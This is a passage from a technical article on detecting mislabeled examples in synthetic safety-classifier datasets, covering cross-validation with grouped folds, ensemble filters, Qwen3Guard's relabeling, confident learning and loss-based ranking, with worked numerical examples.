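Rare classes can lose almost all of their examples to this kind of filter. One of Brodley and Friedl's datasets contains days in an Australian region, graded from 1 (no fire) to 8 (severe fire). A filter based on the majority vote of three models kept 84% of the no-fire days but only about 49 of the 972 days graded 2 or higher. A decision tree's accuracy still rose from 62.0% to 70.6%, because a model that always predicts "no fire" is right about 70% of the time. Brodley and Friedl suspect that the weather measurements couldn't distinguish the grades or that the original grades were too subjective.

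A filter could remove every example of a rare harm category even as overall accuracy improved. A developer should count the flags by given label and policy category before acting on them. If the filter flags 90% of a category's harmful labels, either the labeler got that category badly wrong or the model never learned it. Reading a few dozen examples should usually show which.

The balance of safe and unsafe examples in the training data also shifts predictions near the policy line. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, found that doubling the ratio of safe to unsafe examples from 1:1 made the classifier more permissive and moved some borderline test examples from unsafe to safe. So if a dataset is mostly harmless, cross-validation will probably dispute too many harmful labels and too few harmless ones. Stratified folds don't fix this, because they reproduce the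 same imbalance in every fold. Giving the rarer class more weight in training or using a separate threshold for each class can help.

Separate thresholds for each class also help when a model is poorly calibrated. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the examples to which it gives a 90% probability of some label have that label. Suppose the model gives examples labeled harmless an average probability of 0.97 for their own label, but gives examples labeled harmful only 0.70. A self-confidence of 0.45 is then much more unusual for a harmless label than for a harmful one, but a single cutoff of 0.5 treats them the same. Northcutt and colleagues set each class's threshold at its average self-confidence. Confident learning uses these thresholds to build the confident joint, its estimated table of errors.

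Well-calibrated predictions can still be wrong about the policy, because the models learn to predict the *given* label. If the labeler marks one in ten harmless questions about poisons as harmful, a perfectly calibrated model gives such questions a 10% probability of being labeled harmful, and that probability rises to 100% if the labeler marks all of them as harmful.

### Near-copies and grouped folds

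Cross-validation is especially likely to miss wrong labels in synthetic data, because the pipelines produce so many near-copies. Suppose a generator writes a harmless seed prompt, the pipeline labels it harmful by mistake, and a paraphrasing step adds 20 variants with the same label. If the developer assigns records to five folds at random, each model trains on about 16 of the paraphrases, all with the wrong label. It then predicts "harmful" for the four or so in the held-out fold because they closely resemble its training examples, so none of the 21 records is flagged. Even when a seed has only one paraphrase, there is an 80% chance that the two land in different folds, so the model that checks each one has trained on the other with its wrong label.

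Researchers in other fields have measured how strong this leak can be. In *Lightweight Person-Place Relation Extraction from Historical Newspapers* (2026), the first experiments split person-place pairs at random, although pairs from the same document shared patterns. Keeping each document in a single fold lowered scores by 15 to 37 percentage points. Logistic regression lost the least and a tree-based model the most, which is a reason to prefer simple models when copies might remain. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports near-perfect scores even in control tests designed to contain no useful signal, because duplicates were in different folds. Grouping the duplicates removed the leak.

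Both results concern inflated scores, but copies can also cause an audit to miss label errors through the same mechanism. A model that recognizes an example as a copy of one it trained on predicts the copy's label, which raises measured accuracy in an evaluation and makes the dataset look clean in a label audit.

The remedy is to keep all descendants of a seed in one fold. *HaloGuard 1.0* groups records this way for its train, evaluation and test splits. Each component contains everything that descends from one concept: the base prompt, its harmless counterpart, every version with a jailbreak wrapper or an encoding, and all translations. A hash function assigns the whole component to one split. Splitting record by record could put a prompt and its translation in different splits, and a search for exact duplicates would miss this leak because the two strings differ.

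HaloGuard's developers use components to keep close relatives of test examples out of the training data, where they could inflate test scores. They don't report applying the same grouping to the folds of a label audit. That is an inference from their design, but a fairly direct one, since both uses depend on the model not having seen a close relative of the example. Keeping the harmful and harmless members of a pair in the same fold should also prevent some false flags. Otherwise, a model trained on a forensic question labeled harmless may dispute the correct harmful label on its counterpart because the two share most of their words.

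Some datasets don't record which prompts were derived from which. *Gate AI* (2026), a preprint about an LLM security benchmark, groups records that have the same parent prompt, and also groups texts whose sets of five-character fragments have a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8 (the number of fragments in both texts divided by the number in either). The links are transitive, so if A resembles B and B resembles C, all three go into the same fold. Character fragments won't match a prompt with its Chinese translation, so recording the parent at generation time is safer than reconstructing it later. *Gate AI* also corrects a mistake in its earlier version, which used grouped folds without balancing the labels and so mixed the effect of leakage with that of uneven classes. Stratified grouped folds address both problems by keeping related records together and balancing the labels across folds.

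A developer can test whether the grouping works by shuffling the labels and rerunning cross-validation. *Model validation in machine learning* recommends this as a general check, because performance should drop to chance when the labels are random. To detect near-copies, the developer has to give each seed and all its paraphrases the same random label. If the models still predict held-out labels better than chance, the grouping has missed some near-copies, leaving them split between the training and held-out data.

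When a seed and its paraphrases are kept in the same fold, a mislabeled seed with 20 paraphrases may produce 21 flags for one mistake, so it is better to review seeds than records. If only one paraphrase in the group is flagged, the paraphrasing step may have changed its meaning, and the seed's label may be fine. Grouping will probably also lead to more flags on correct labels for unusual subjects, because the models can't train on the most similar examples.

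Grouping by seed doesn't help when the labeler makes the same mistake on many independently written seeds, as with the sarin questions. A more drastic version would hold out an entire policy subcategory, so that the model judges questions about sarin treatment using what it learned from questions about other poisonings. This might expose the error, but it would also flag correct labels wherever the policy treats one subject differently from similar ones.

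### Majority and consensus filters

Using several kinds of model can reduce the effect of any one model's mistakes. Brodley and Friedl trained a decision tree, a nearest-neighbor classifier and a linear classifier on the same folds. Their majority filter flags a label when more than half of the models predict a different one, and their consensus filter flags it only when all of them do.

Suppose each of three models is wrong on 10% of examples, independently of the others, and that there are only two labels. The majority filter flags a correct label when at least two models are wrong:

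3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Suppose three models each have a 10% chance of being wrong about an example, independently of one another. A majority filter, which flags a label when at least two models disagree with it, has a 2.8% chance of flagging a correct label and the same chance of missing a wrong one. A consensus filter flags a label only when all three models disagree with it. This lowers the chance of flagging a correct label to 0.1³, or 0.1%, but raises the chance of missing a wrong one to 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%.

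In a dataset of 10,000 examples with 600 wrong labels, a single model would flag 540 of the wrong labels and 940 correct ones. The majority filter would flag about 583 wrong labels and 263 correct ones, and the consensus filter would flag about 437 wrong labels and 9 correct ones. The majority filter would find far more errors, but reviewers using the consensus filter would spend almost no time checking correct labels.

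The figures depend heavily on whether the models' errors are independent. In the middle rows of this table, all three models fail together on 5% of examples and each fails independently on about 5.3% of the rest, so each is still wrong on 10% of examples.

| Errors of the three models | Filter | Correct labels flagged | Wrong labels missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Majority | 2.8% | 2.8% |
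| Independent | Consensus | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Half shared | Majority | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Half shared | Consensus | 5.0% | 19.2% |
| Fully shared | Either | 10% | 10% |

When the models share half of their errors, the consensus filter flags 50 times as many correct labels. In the dataset of 10,000, it flags about 471 correct labels and 485 wrong ones, so only about half of its flags are right. When the models share all their errors, both filters do exactly as well as one model, so the two extra models don't help.

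Models that train on the same synthetic labels are likely to share many errors. They tend to find the same boundary examples difficult, and if they all use the same embeddings, they lack the same information. If the labeler makes a consistent error, all three models can learn the same wrong rule, and both filters then miss nearly every instance of the error. Different embedding models might help with the first two problems but not the third.

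Brodley and Friedl's results differ greatly from what independent errors would produce. They randomly swapped labels in five datasets, between classes that experts said people confuse, and checked which swaps the filters found. On satellite images of land cover, at the lowest noise setting, the nearest-neighbor classifier alone flagged 18% of the unswapped labels, the majority filter 16%, and the consensus filter 6%. If all three models had that 18% error rate and erred independently, the majority filter would have flagged about 9% and the consensus filter about 0.6%. Some of the excess may be real errors in the original data, which Brodley and Friedl had to count as correct. At the highest noise setting, the consensus filter missed between 50% and 76% of the swapped labels, depending on the dataset.

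Brodley and Friedl recommend the majority filter when data is plentiful and the consensus filter when it is scarce. They used the filters to delete examples automatically, and keeping mislabeled examples usually hurt their classifiers more than losing correctly labeled ones. With 14% of the land-cover labels randomly swapped, deleting the examples flagged by the majority filter raised a nearest-neighbor classifier's accuracy from 76.5% to 85.0%, while deleting those flagged by the consensus filter raised it to 82.8%. Synthetic safety data is usually plentiful, which favors the majority filter, but boundary examples may be scarce. The random swaps were also easier to detect than a language model's errors, which tend to cluster on particular content.

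### How Qwen3Guard's developers relabeled their data

The Qwen Team used similar methods at the scale of current training sets to build Qwen3Guard, a family of safety classifiers from 2025. It collected more than 1.19 million examples, some human-labeled and some synthetic. Several Qwen models labeled the unlabeled data by vote, with a small set of human-labeled examples as a reference. These labels reached an F1 score above 0.9 on human-labeled validation data (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). The Qwen Team still considered the training data noisy. The data also had too few examples labeled "controversial", a third label for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the policy in force.

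To find more of these, the Qwen Team split the dataset into halves, A and B. It trained two models on A with different ratios of safe to unsafe examples, so that the "strict" model leaned toward predicting unsafe and the "loose" one toward predicting safe. It chose the ratios by checking how strict or permissive the models became on validation data. Both models then labeled B. If they gave an example the same label, the team used that label; otherwise, it labeled the example "controversial". The team then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

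This is two-fold cross-validation with two models per fold, and every new label comes from models that did not train on the example. However, the Qwen Team describes the ratios inconsistently. It first reports that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, then says that the strict model had the extra safe examples. One description may be reversed. The procedure only requires that the models lean in opposite directions.

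The Qwen Team ran a second round, which it calls label distillation, to reduce the remaining label noise. It split the data in half again and used models trained on each half to improve the labels of the other. The teacher was Qwen3-32B, which is much larger than the classifiers.

The Qwen Team measured both steps by their effect on the 4-billion-parameter classifier. The controversial label lets a user run the classifier in strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe, or in loose mode, which counts it as safe. The better of the two modes beat a classifier trained without the label on 9 of 14 English benchmarks, tied on 2 and lost on 3. The largest gains were on benchmarks with permissive labels. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, F1 was 71.1 without the label, 80.9 in loose mode and 66.2 in strict mode. Choosing the better mode for each benchmark after seeing the scores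 overstates the benefit, since an application has to choose one in advance. Most of the gain seems to come from matching each benchmark's policy, so it is weak evidence that the new labels are more accurate.

Label distillation had a smaller effect. Average F1 rose by 0.47 points in strict mode and 1.10 in loose mode on prompts, and by 0.50 and 0.76 on responses. Individual changes ranged from a gain of 3.3 points to a loss of 1.3. The Qwen Team credits the removal of noisy labels, which is plausible, but benchmark scores don't show whether the changed labels follow the policy. A small classifier may also improve because a stronger teacher labels borderline cases more consistently, whether or not those labels are right.

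For a developer with a written policy, the main risk in copying this method is how it treats disagreements. Two models may disagree about a forensic chemist's question because the policy is unclear, or because the question is hard for models even though the policy clearly allows it. Labeling the question "controversial" is reasonable only in the first case. The Qwen Team also describes splitting its data evenly but doesn't mention keeping related prompts in the same half, although it translated its data into 15 more languages and generated safe and unsafe prompts in pairs. If translations of one mislabeled prompt fell into both halves, a model trained on one half could have repeated the error when labeling the other.

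## Using confident learning to estimate and locate label errors

The number of disagreements between labels and cross-validation predictions is a poor estimate of how many labels are wrong, because some disagreements are the model's mistakes. Confident learning starts from the same out-of-fold predictions but leaves out records on which the model has low confidence. It then estimates how many labels of each kind are wrong and uses the estimate to decide how many records to flag. Northcutt and colleagues built it from older counting and threshold methods and released it as an open-source Python package, cleanlab.

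Confident learning uses the given labels and, for every record, an out-of-fold probability for each label. Nobody has to check any labels first, and there is little to tune apart from the model and the number of folds.

### Thresholds and the confident joint

The calculation has three steps:

1. For each label j, average the out-of-fold probability of j over the records labeled j. This average is the threshold tⱼ.
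2. Count each record labeled i toward cell (i, j) of a table if its probability of j is at least tⱼ. A record that reaches several thresholds counts only toward the label with the largest probability, and a record that reaches none doesn't count at all. The table of counts, C, is the confident joint.
3. Rescale each row so that it adds up to nᵢ, the number of records labeled i, and divide by the total number of records, n:

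Q̂(i, j) = [C(i, j) / Σₗ C(i, l)] × nᵢ / n

Q̂(i, j) is the estimated share of all records whose given label is i and true label is j. The cells where i and j differ are the estimated label errors.

Take an invented dataset of 10,000 records, of which a labeler marked 4,000 as harmful and 6,000 as harmless. The records labeled harmful have an average probability of 0.80 for that label, and the records labeled harmless have an average of 0.90 for theirs, so these are the two thresholds. Four of the records, also with invented probabilities, come out like this:

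| Record | Given label | Probability of harmful | Probability of harmless | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I kill a frozen program?" | Harmful | 0.04 | 0.96 | Counts as harmless: suspected error |
| "How do I forge a concert ticket?" | Harmful | 0.93 | 0.07 | Counts as harmful |
| "How do investigators recognize arson, and which methods do they usually miss?" | Harmless | 0.85 | 0.15 | Counts as harmful: suspected error |
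| "How do forensic chemists identify the fuel used in a fire?" | Harmless | 0.70 | 0.30 | Reaches neither threshold |

The label on the forensic question is correct, but the model gives "harmful" a probability of 0.70, so plain cross-validation would flag the label as an error. Confident learning leaves the question out of the count because 0.70 is below the threshold for harmful. MIT's *Label Errors* (2024), a set of lecture slides on the method, applies the same procedure to eight animal pictures. One picture's predicted probabilities all fall below their thresholds, and the slides mark it as out of distribution, meaning unlike the rest of the data. In safety data, such a record could just as easily be a boundary example.

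The counts for the complete dataset are:

| Given label | Counts as harmful | Counts as harmless | Reaches neither threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (4,000) | 3,100 | 310 | 590 |
| Harmless (6,000) | 120 | 5,000 | 880 |

Only 3,410 of the 4,000 records labeled harmful count toward a cell, so rescaling multiplies that row by 4,000/3,410, and its 310 suspected errors become about 364. Rescaling multiplies the row for records labeled harmless by 6,000/5,120, and its 120 suspected errors become about 141. An estimated 364 harmless records are therefore labeled harmful and 141 harmful records are labeled harmless, a noise rate of about 5.0%. The estimated class error rates are about 5.8% for a (364 of 6,223 truly harmless records) and about 3.7% for b (141 of 3,777 truly harmful records).

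Rescaling assumes that the 1,470 uncounted records are mislabeled about as often as the counted ones with the same label. I doubt this holds for safety data, where the uncounted records probably include many boundary examples. The formula gives a noise rate of 5.0% regardless, but the true noise rate would be 4.3% if all 1,470 labels were correct and 7.2% if one in five were wrong.

With two labels, a record can reach both thresholds only if the thresholds add up to 1 or less. The model would then be useless anyway, because it would assign records labeled harmful no higher an average probability of harm than records labeled harmless. Records that reach more than one threshold matter more when the labels are policy categories.

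With many categories, a cell with a high count can also show that two of them overlap. The largest error cell that Northcutt and colleagues found in ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 classes, contained 645 pictures labeled "projectile" that the method counted as "missile". A missile is a projectile, so the problem is in the list of classes. A high count between "fraud" and "cybercrime" could likewise mean that the policy doesn't specify where a phishing email belongs.

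### Choosing which records to flag

The simplest choice is to flag the suspected errors in the confident joint. In the example, these are 310 records labeled harmful and 120 labeled harmless. These 430 records include the frozen-program and arson questions but not the forensic question.

Pruning by class uses the rescaled estimates instead. For each given label, it flags the estimated number of mislabeled records, starting with those lowest in self-confidence (the probability of the given label). Here it flags 364 records labeled harmful and 141 labeled harmless. These include all 430 from the confident joint, plus another 54 labeled harmful and 21 labeled harmless. The forensic question has a self-confidence of only 0.30, so it could well be one of the 21.

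For each pair of labels (i, j), pruning by estimated noise rate flags the n × Q̂(i, j) records labeled i whose probability of j exceeds their probability of i by the most. With two labels, it flags the same records as pruning by class, because one probability determines the other.

The two rules can rank records differently when there are more than two labels. Suppose record A is labeled "weapons" and has probabilities of 0.10 for weapons, 0.45 for fraud and 0.45 for harmless. Record B has the same label, with probabilities of 0.20, 0.78 and 0.02. Pruning by class flags A before B because A's self-confidence is lower. For the weapons–fraud pair, pruning by noise rate flags B first because its gap is 0.58 and A's is 0.35. A's label looks wrong, but fraud and harmless have equal probability, so the correct label is unclear. A stricter option is to flag only the records that both rules select.

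Reviewers also need to know which flags to read first. Northcutt and colleagues got good results from sorting by the normalized margin, which is the probability of the given label minus the largest probability of any other label. The margins here are −0.92 for the frozen program, −0.70 for arson, −0.40 for the forensic question and +0.86 for the forged ticket. A single list sorted from the lowest margin up tends to put harmless prompts labeled "harmful" first. Every wrong "harmful" label in the confident joint has a margin of −0.80 or lower, because the threshold for harmless is 0.90, while a wrong "harmless" label can have a margin of −0.60. A reviewer who stops partway down may therefore miss harmful prompts labeled "harmless", so a separate list for each given label is safer.

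The cleanlab package does all of this in one function call. Its source code lists seven rules for selecting records, including plain disagreement, and the default is pruning by noise rate. The 2019 paper's default was the confident joint, so in the example the software would flag about 505 records, while the paper's method flags 430. Developers who report a flag count should name the rule. The function receives only labels and probabilities, so it can't check that the probabilities are out-of-fold.

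Northcutt and colleagues compared the rules on CIFAR-10 after randomly switching labels at rates that differed by class. With 20% of the labels wrong and every kind of switch possible, the results were:

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Confident joint | 67% | 86% |
| Pruning by class | 64% | 96% |
| Pruning by noise rate | 65% | 93% |
| Both pruning rules | 67% | 93% |

The differences between rules are small next to the share of false flags. A third of the flags were on correct labels, even though the errors were of the kind that the method assumes. The confident joint's figures imply that it flagged about 11% of all correct labels. If it did the same in a dataset with 5% noise and still caught 86% of the errors, only about 30% of its flags would be right. The real share would probably be higher, since a model trained on cleaner data should make fewer mistakes, but a developer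 shouldn't expect the 67% found in this test.

After dropping the flagged records, Northcutt and colleagues also reweight the remaining ones. They multiply each class's training loss by the estimated number of records that truly belong to the class, divided by the estimated number of those that are correctly labeled. In the example, the weights are 1.04 for harmful and 1.06 for harmless, so they would hardly change training, but reweighting would matter for a rare category that lost half its examples.

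### Why each class needs its own threshold

Suppose a model trained mostly on harmless text gives records labeled harmful an average 0.45 probability of being harmful, and records labeled harmless an average 0.97 probability of being harmless. The generator has written a request for help deceiving an elderly relative, the pipeline has labeled it harmless, and the model gives it a 0.48 probability of being harmful. Plain cross-validation would miss the error because "harmless" is still the more probable label. Confident learning uses the 0.45 average as the threshold for the harmful class, so it counts the request as harmful.

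The threshold works because it moves with the model's bias. If a model adds the same amount to every record's probability of a label, the average that sets the threshold rises by the same amount, so each record stays on the same side of it. Northcutt and colleagues prove this for a slightly more general case, in which the model can also scale each class's probabilities. Plain disagreement doesn't adjust for bias, so in the extreme case where one class always gets the highest probability, it flags every record labeled with any other class.

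However, a low threshold can also flag correct labels. With a threshold of 0.45, a correctly labeled harmless question counts as harmful if the model gives it even a moderate probability of harm, and safety datasets deliberately include many such questions. Northcutt and colleagues mention setting the threshold at a high percentile, such as the 90th, instead of the average. That should produce fewer and more reliable flags, but they did not test it, and their proofs cover only the average.

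### When the method finds every error

Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the confident joint contains exactly the mislabeled records and Q̂ matches the true table apart from rounding. The main version of the theorem has four conditions:

- The noise is class-conditional, so every record of a given true class has the same chance of each wrong label.
- Records that truly belong to a class are more likely to get its label than records of any other class are. With two labels this only requires a + b < 1.
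- No record reaches more than one threshold.
- The model's probabilities may be wrong for every record, but never by enough to move a record across a threshold.

The last condition compares the model with an ideal one that is given each record's true class and the error rates, but not which labels had flipped. In the invented dataset, an ideal model would give every truly harmless record a 94.2% probability of being labeled harmless, and the threshold would be 92.0%. So an error of just over two percentage points on a single record can break the condition. For truly harmful records, the margin is about eight points. The MIT slides illustrate the theorem with an ideal probability of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.6, which allows the model's probability to be a third too low. I think that example overstates how much error the theorem tolerates when most labels are right.

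Exact recovery also implies that every record counts toward some cell. In the invented dataset, 1,470 records don't, so the theorem's conditions can't all hold there. The same is presumably true of most real datasets. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect the method to degrade gradually when the model is slightly off, but experiments are needed to measure its actual accuracy.

### Whether synthetic harm labels meet the conditions

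The requirement that a + b stay below 1 is easy to meet, because only a labeler worse than random guessing would violate it. The assumption of class-conditional noise is much harder to defend when a language model assigned the labels.

Suppose 500 of the 3,100 records counted as correctly labeled harmful are really harmless questions about treating nerve-agent exposure, and the labeler misread the same clause each time. The models in all the folds learn this error, so confident learning counts the questions as correctly labeled. The estimated noise rate stays at 5.0%, but the true rate is about 10%. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports a large shortfall on scanned documents, where confident learning estimated that 2.0% to 6.0% of labels were wrong, but a review found wrong or unsure labels on 11.8% of pages.

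Confident learning can miss label errors even when they aren't fully consistent. If the labeler marks 30% of harmless poison-treatment questions as harmful, apparently at random, a well-calibrated model gives all of these questions a 70% probability of being labeled harmless. That is below the threshold of 0.90, so the wrong labels don't enter the confident joint. Plain cross-validation would flag them, since 70% is more than half. The higher threshold that kept the forensic question from being flagged also hides these errors, and the method can't distinguish the two cases from the probabilities alone.

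The model's predictions also have to reflect the policy's distinctions. *Adjudicator* (2025), which proposes a group of language-model agents for correcting labels, argues that confident learning struggles with "nuanced semantic distinctions" and with errors that take outside knowledge to spot. Northcutt and colleagues saw a similar problem on Amazon product reviews, where they used logistic regression on averaged word embeddings. Most flags looked reasonable to them, except on sarcasm. For example, the method flagged a one-star review that read "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b." The star rating was right, but the words looked like praise. A similar model would have the same problem with a harmful request phrased in friendly, professional language.

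A developer can skip cross-validation by taking probabilities from a model that wasn't trained on the dataset. Northcutt and colleagues did this with WebVision, a collection of over a million web images, and found its suspected errors in three minutes on a laptop. For safety data, an existing safety classifier could supply the probabilities, and it wouldn't have learned the labeler's consistent errors. But it would have learned someone else's policy, so many of its flags would mark differences between that policy and the developer's.

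The reference sample provides a check on the confident learning estimate. If reviewers find a noise rate of 10%, with an interval that excludes 5%, and confident learning estimates 5%, then the model must be failing to detect many errors. The next step is to identify the errors in the sample that the method didn't flag and check whether they share a policy clause. If the two estimates agree, the result is less informative, because false flags and missed errors can cancel out.

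### The test on ten benchmark test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) ran the first large test of confident learning on naturally occurring label errors. They trained a model for each of ten widely used test sets (six image, three text and one audio). Where a dataset had a separate training set, they usually trained on that first and then fine-tuned on the test set with cross-validation. They used Q̂ to estimate the number of errors and flagged that many records, starting with the lowest normalized margin.

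Five crowd workers then judged each flagged item independently. They saw the given label and the model's suggestion in random order, along with typical examples of each, and said whether the item matched one, both or neither. The study counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers supported it. For the two largest datasets, workers checked random samples of the flagged items.

Across the ten datasets, workers confirmed an average of 51% of the flags, and the estimated error rate averaged 3.3%. The rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of doodles. Workers checked only flagged items, so these rates are lower bounds if the workers' judgments were correct.

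The 51% depends on a generous definition of an error. An item with no majority for any answer also counted as mislabeled, which matters especially for text:

| Test set | Flags checked | Confirmed as errors | Majority chose the model's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (forum posts) | 93 | 82 (88%) | 22 (24%) |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 (55%) | 173 (13%) |
| Amazon Reviews | 1,000 | 732 (73%) | 302 (30%) |
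| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 (54%) | 1,428 (26%) |

IMDB is the closest of these to safety data, since it is text with two labels. Most workers preferred the opposite label for only 13% of its flagged reviews. Another 42% had no majority, perhaps because the review was mixed or the workers read quickly. Flipping every flagged IMDB label would have made many more labels worse than better, but the flags were still useful for choosing which reviews to reread.

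Experts later checked how many errors the method had missed. They reviewed 1,934 ImageNet pictures, spending 67 seconds on each label where the crowd workers had spent about 5, and found errors in 41% of the flagged pictures and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of all pictures were unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate of ImageNet's error rate from 6% to nearly 20%. Most of the unflagged errors were pictures that fit two classes, a problem with no direct counterpart when the labels are harmful and harmless. The experts chose the model's label for 17.7% of the flagged pictures and 3.2% of the unflagged ones. By my arithmetic, the method had flagged roughly 40% of these clear mistakes and missed the rest.

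*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports a similar precision on ImageNet. It compares confident learning with agreement between two strong models, and about 54% of the 82 images that only confident learning flagged were real problems.

### Uses on safety data since 2025

Published uses of confident learning on toxicity or safety labels since 2025 appear rare, though people still use it on other text. *Usage frequency and application variety of research methods* (2026), a study of library science papers, used cleanlab with five-fold validation to clean an expanded training set before fitting its final classifier. Its labels sort papers by research method, so the result is weak evidence of how well confident learning works on harm labels.

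MIT's teaching slides *Advanced Confident Learning* (2024) contain the closest proposal to using confident learning on synthetic safety data. They suggest generating 1,000 pictures of cats and 1,000 of dogs, labeling each with the requested animal, and running the method on all 2,000 to remove or fix errors automatically. A pipeline that labels each prompt by the instruction used to generate it has the same structure. The slides report no measurements and note that the step matters little for cats and dogs. It should matter more for boundary prompts, though the method is also more likely to flag correct labels there.

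Developers of safety classifiers have mostly described ways of cleaning their data other than confident learning. Ilin and colleagues model the training loss. The pipeline in *DT-Guard* (2026) starts with 1.9 million samples from six safety domains, relabels them with the language model GLM-5.1, and compares the new safety labels with the old ones, with voting and expert checks. In *Protect* (2025), a teacher model changed about 21% of the original labels, mainly from failing a safety check to passing it. Relabeling is appealing when the original datasets followed different policies, because a language model can apply one policy to all of them, while confident learning can only look for labels that don't fit the pattern of the others.

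The closest recent evidence on harm labels comes from simple mismatches between a classifier's predictions and the labels, not from confident learning. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a classifier whose predictions differed from 597 of 1,922 test labels in HateXplain, a dataset of posts that crowd workers had sorted into hate speech, offensive and normal. Two researchers with experience in hate speech detection reread those 597 posts and judged the labels on 335 of them (56%) to be problematic. They knew that the classifier's prediction differed from the label on every post they read, which may have raised the figure. Some of the problems came from the unclear boundary between "offensive" and "hate speech", which a higher threshold for flagging wouldn't resolve.

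## Using training loss and nearest neighbors to find suspect labels

Cross-validation and confident learning usually require training several models. A developer can use less compute by training one model and recording its loss on each example during training. Another approach is to compare each example's label with the labels of the most similar texts, without training a model.

### Why wrong labels keep a high loss

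Cross-entropy loss measures how badly a model fits a label. If the model gives the label in the dataset a probability of p, the loss is −ln p. The loss is 0.05 when p is 0.95 and 3.00 when p is 0.05. Training changes the model's weights to lower the average loss.

A training set might contain 50 similar questions about crashed software, of which the labeler marked 49 harmless and one, "How do I kill a frozen program?", harmful. Early in training, the model doesn't yet distinguish the questions, so it gives them all the same probability of being harmful. The average loss is lowest when that probability is 1 in 50, or 0.02. Each correct label then has a loss of 0.02, and the wrong one has a loss of 3.91. To fit the wrong label too, the model has to learn something specific to that question, such as its exact wording. This is memorization, and it usually takes more passes over the data (epochs)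 because it lowers the loss on only one example.

If the labeler had marked 15 of the 50 questions harmful, the shared probability would settle at 0.30. The wrong labels would have a loss of 1.20 and the correct ones 0.36, a much smaller gap. If it had marked all 50 harmful, there would be no correct labels to counteract the wrong ones, and the loss would fall as quickly as for any common pattern. Training loss therefore can't reveal a consistent labeler error.

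### When to stop training

The difference in loss between wrong and correct labels shrinks as the model memorizes the wrong ones. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* measures this with the AUC on CIFAR-10 images with human labels, 40% of them wrong. The AUC here is the chance that a random wrong label has a higher loss than a random correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.980 after two epochs. After 40 epochs, the model had memorized about 99% of the wrong labels, and the AUC had fallen to 0.757.

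Loss was worse at identifying wrong labels for text classifiers. The same preprint fine-tuned three language models, two for 20 epochs and one for six, on news articles with human label errors and on sentence tasks with random errors. At the end of training, the loss had an average AUC of 0.564 over nine settings. For one model on the news articles, the AUC was 0.460, so wrong labels tended to have slightly lower losses than correct ones. A developer should therefore use losses from a copy of the model saved early in training, not from the finished classifier.

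Stopping too early causes the opposite problem, because the model hasn't yet learned the harder correct labels. On CIFAR-100, after two epochs of training on entirely clean labels, a model's predictions still differed from 8.8% of them. On photographs of 101 dishes, a model learned only about half of the training labels in two epochs. The preprint's own detection method, which compares gradients instead of losses, then flagged about 53% of the photographs when 40% had wrong labels.

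The reference sample helps the developer choose when to stop training. If it shows that 6% of labels are wrong and the model agrees with 99% of the labels it trained on, the model has memorized at least five out of six wrong ones. Agreement well above 94% proves that the model has memorized some wrong labels, though it may have done so even at 94% or below. The developer can also save the losses after every epoch and check which epoch's ranking puts the reference sample's errors nearest the top. With only 24 errors in the sample, small differences between epochs mean little.

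### Ranking by the loss of a pretrained language model

The simplest method sorts the examples by loss and sends those with the highest loss to a reviewer. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) fine-tuned a pretrained language model on each dataset's training split and then ranked the examples in other splits. The model had never trained on the labels it was checking, so it couldn't have memorized them. Checking the training data the same way requires cross-validation.

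Since −ln p rises as p falls, this ranking is identical to sorting by self-confidence, the probability of the given label. What Chong and colleagues add is evidence on how much the choice of model matters. For some tests they built realistic errors by replacing final labels with labels from annotators who had disagreed. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about equal to the noise rate for a random one:

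| Dataset | Confident learning with a simpler model | Loss of one language model | Loss from three models, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews, real errors (top of the ranking only) | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Parts of speech in tweets, 5% errors from dissenting annotators | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Sentence pairs, 5% errors from dissenting annotators | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Parts of speech in tweets, majority votes that experts overruled | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

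Most of the improvement over the confident learning baseline comes from the language model, because the baseline used much weaker classifiers built on word vectors. When Chong and colleagues applied confident learning to their three-model average, the scores on both tweet tests and the sentence pairs changed by 0.01 or less. Across 13 language models, those with lower loss on the task were better at detecting errors. A developer with a fixed budget would probably gain more from a stronger model than from a more elaborate rule for interpreting its probabilities.

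The last row of the table is the closest example of a labeler making consistent errors. Crowd workers' majority votes differed from expert labels on about 20% of the words, and many of those mistakes were systematic. In the top 20% of the ranking, 47% of the labels were wrong, compared with about 20% in a random sample. The ranking therefore helped, but the model had also learned many of the crowd's mistakes from its training labels.

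Chong and colleagues also found that random label flips had distinctively high losses, while the losses of realistic human errors varied widely and overlapped with those of correct labels. Tests with random flips therefore make these methods look better than they are. The losses of a language model's labeling errors should overlap too, since those errors, like human ones, depend on the text, but Chong and colleagues studied only human labels.

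Chong and colleagues also rechecked an earlier estimate of how often flags are right. Crowd workers in Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller's study had confirmed 55% of the 1,310 IMDB flags. With stricter controls against careless workers, the figure fell to 41%. Most of the change came from reviews on which the first group of workers had reached no majority.

### Fitting a mixture to the losses

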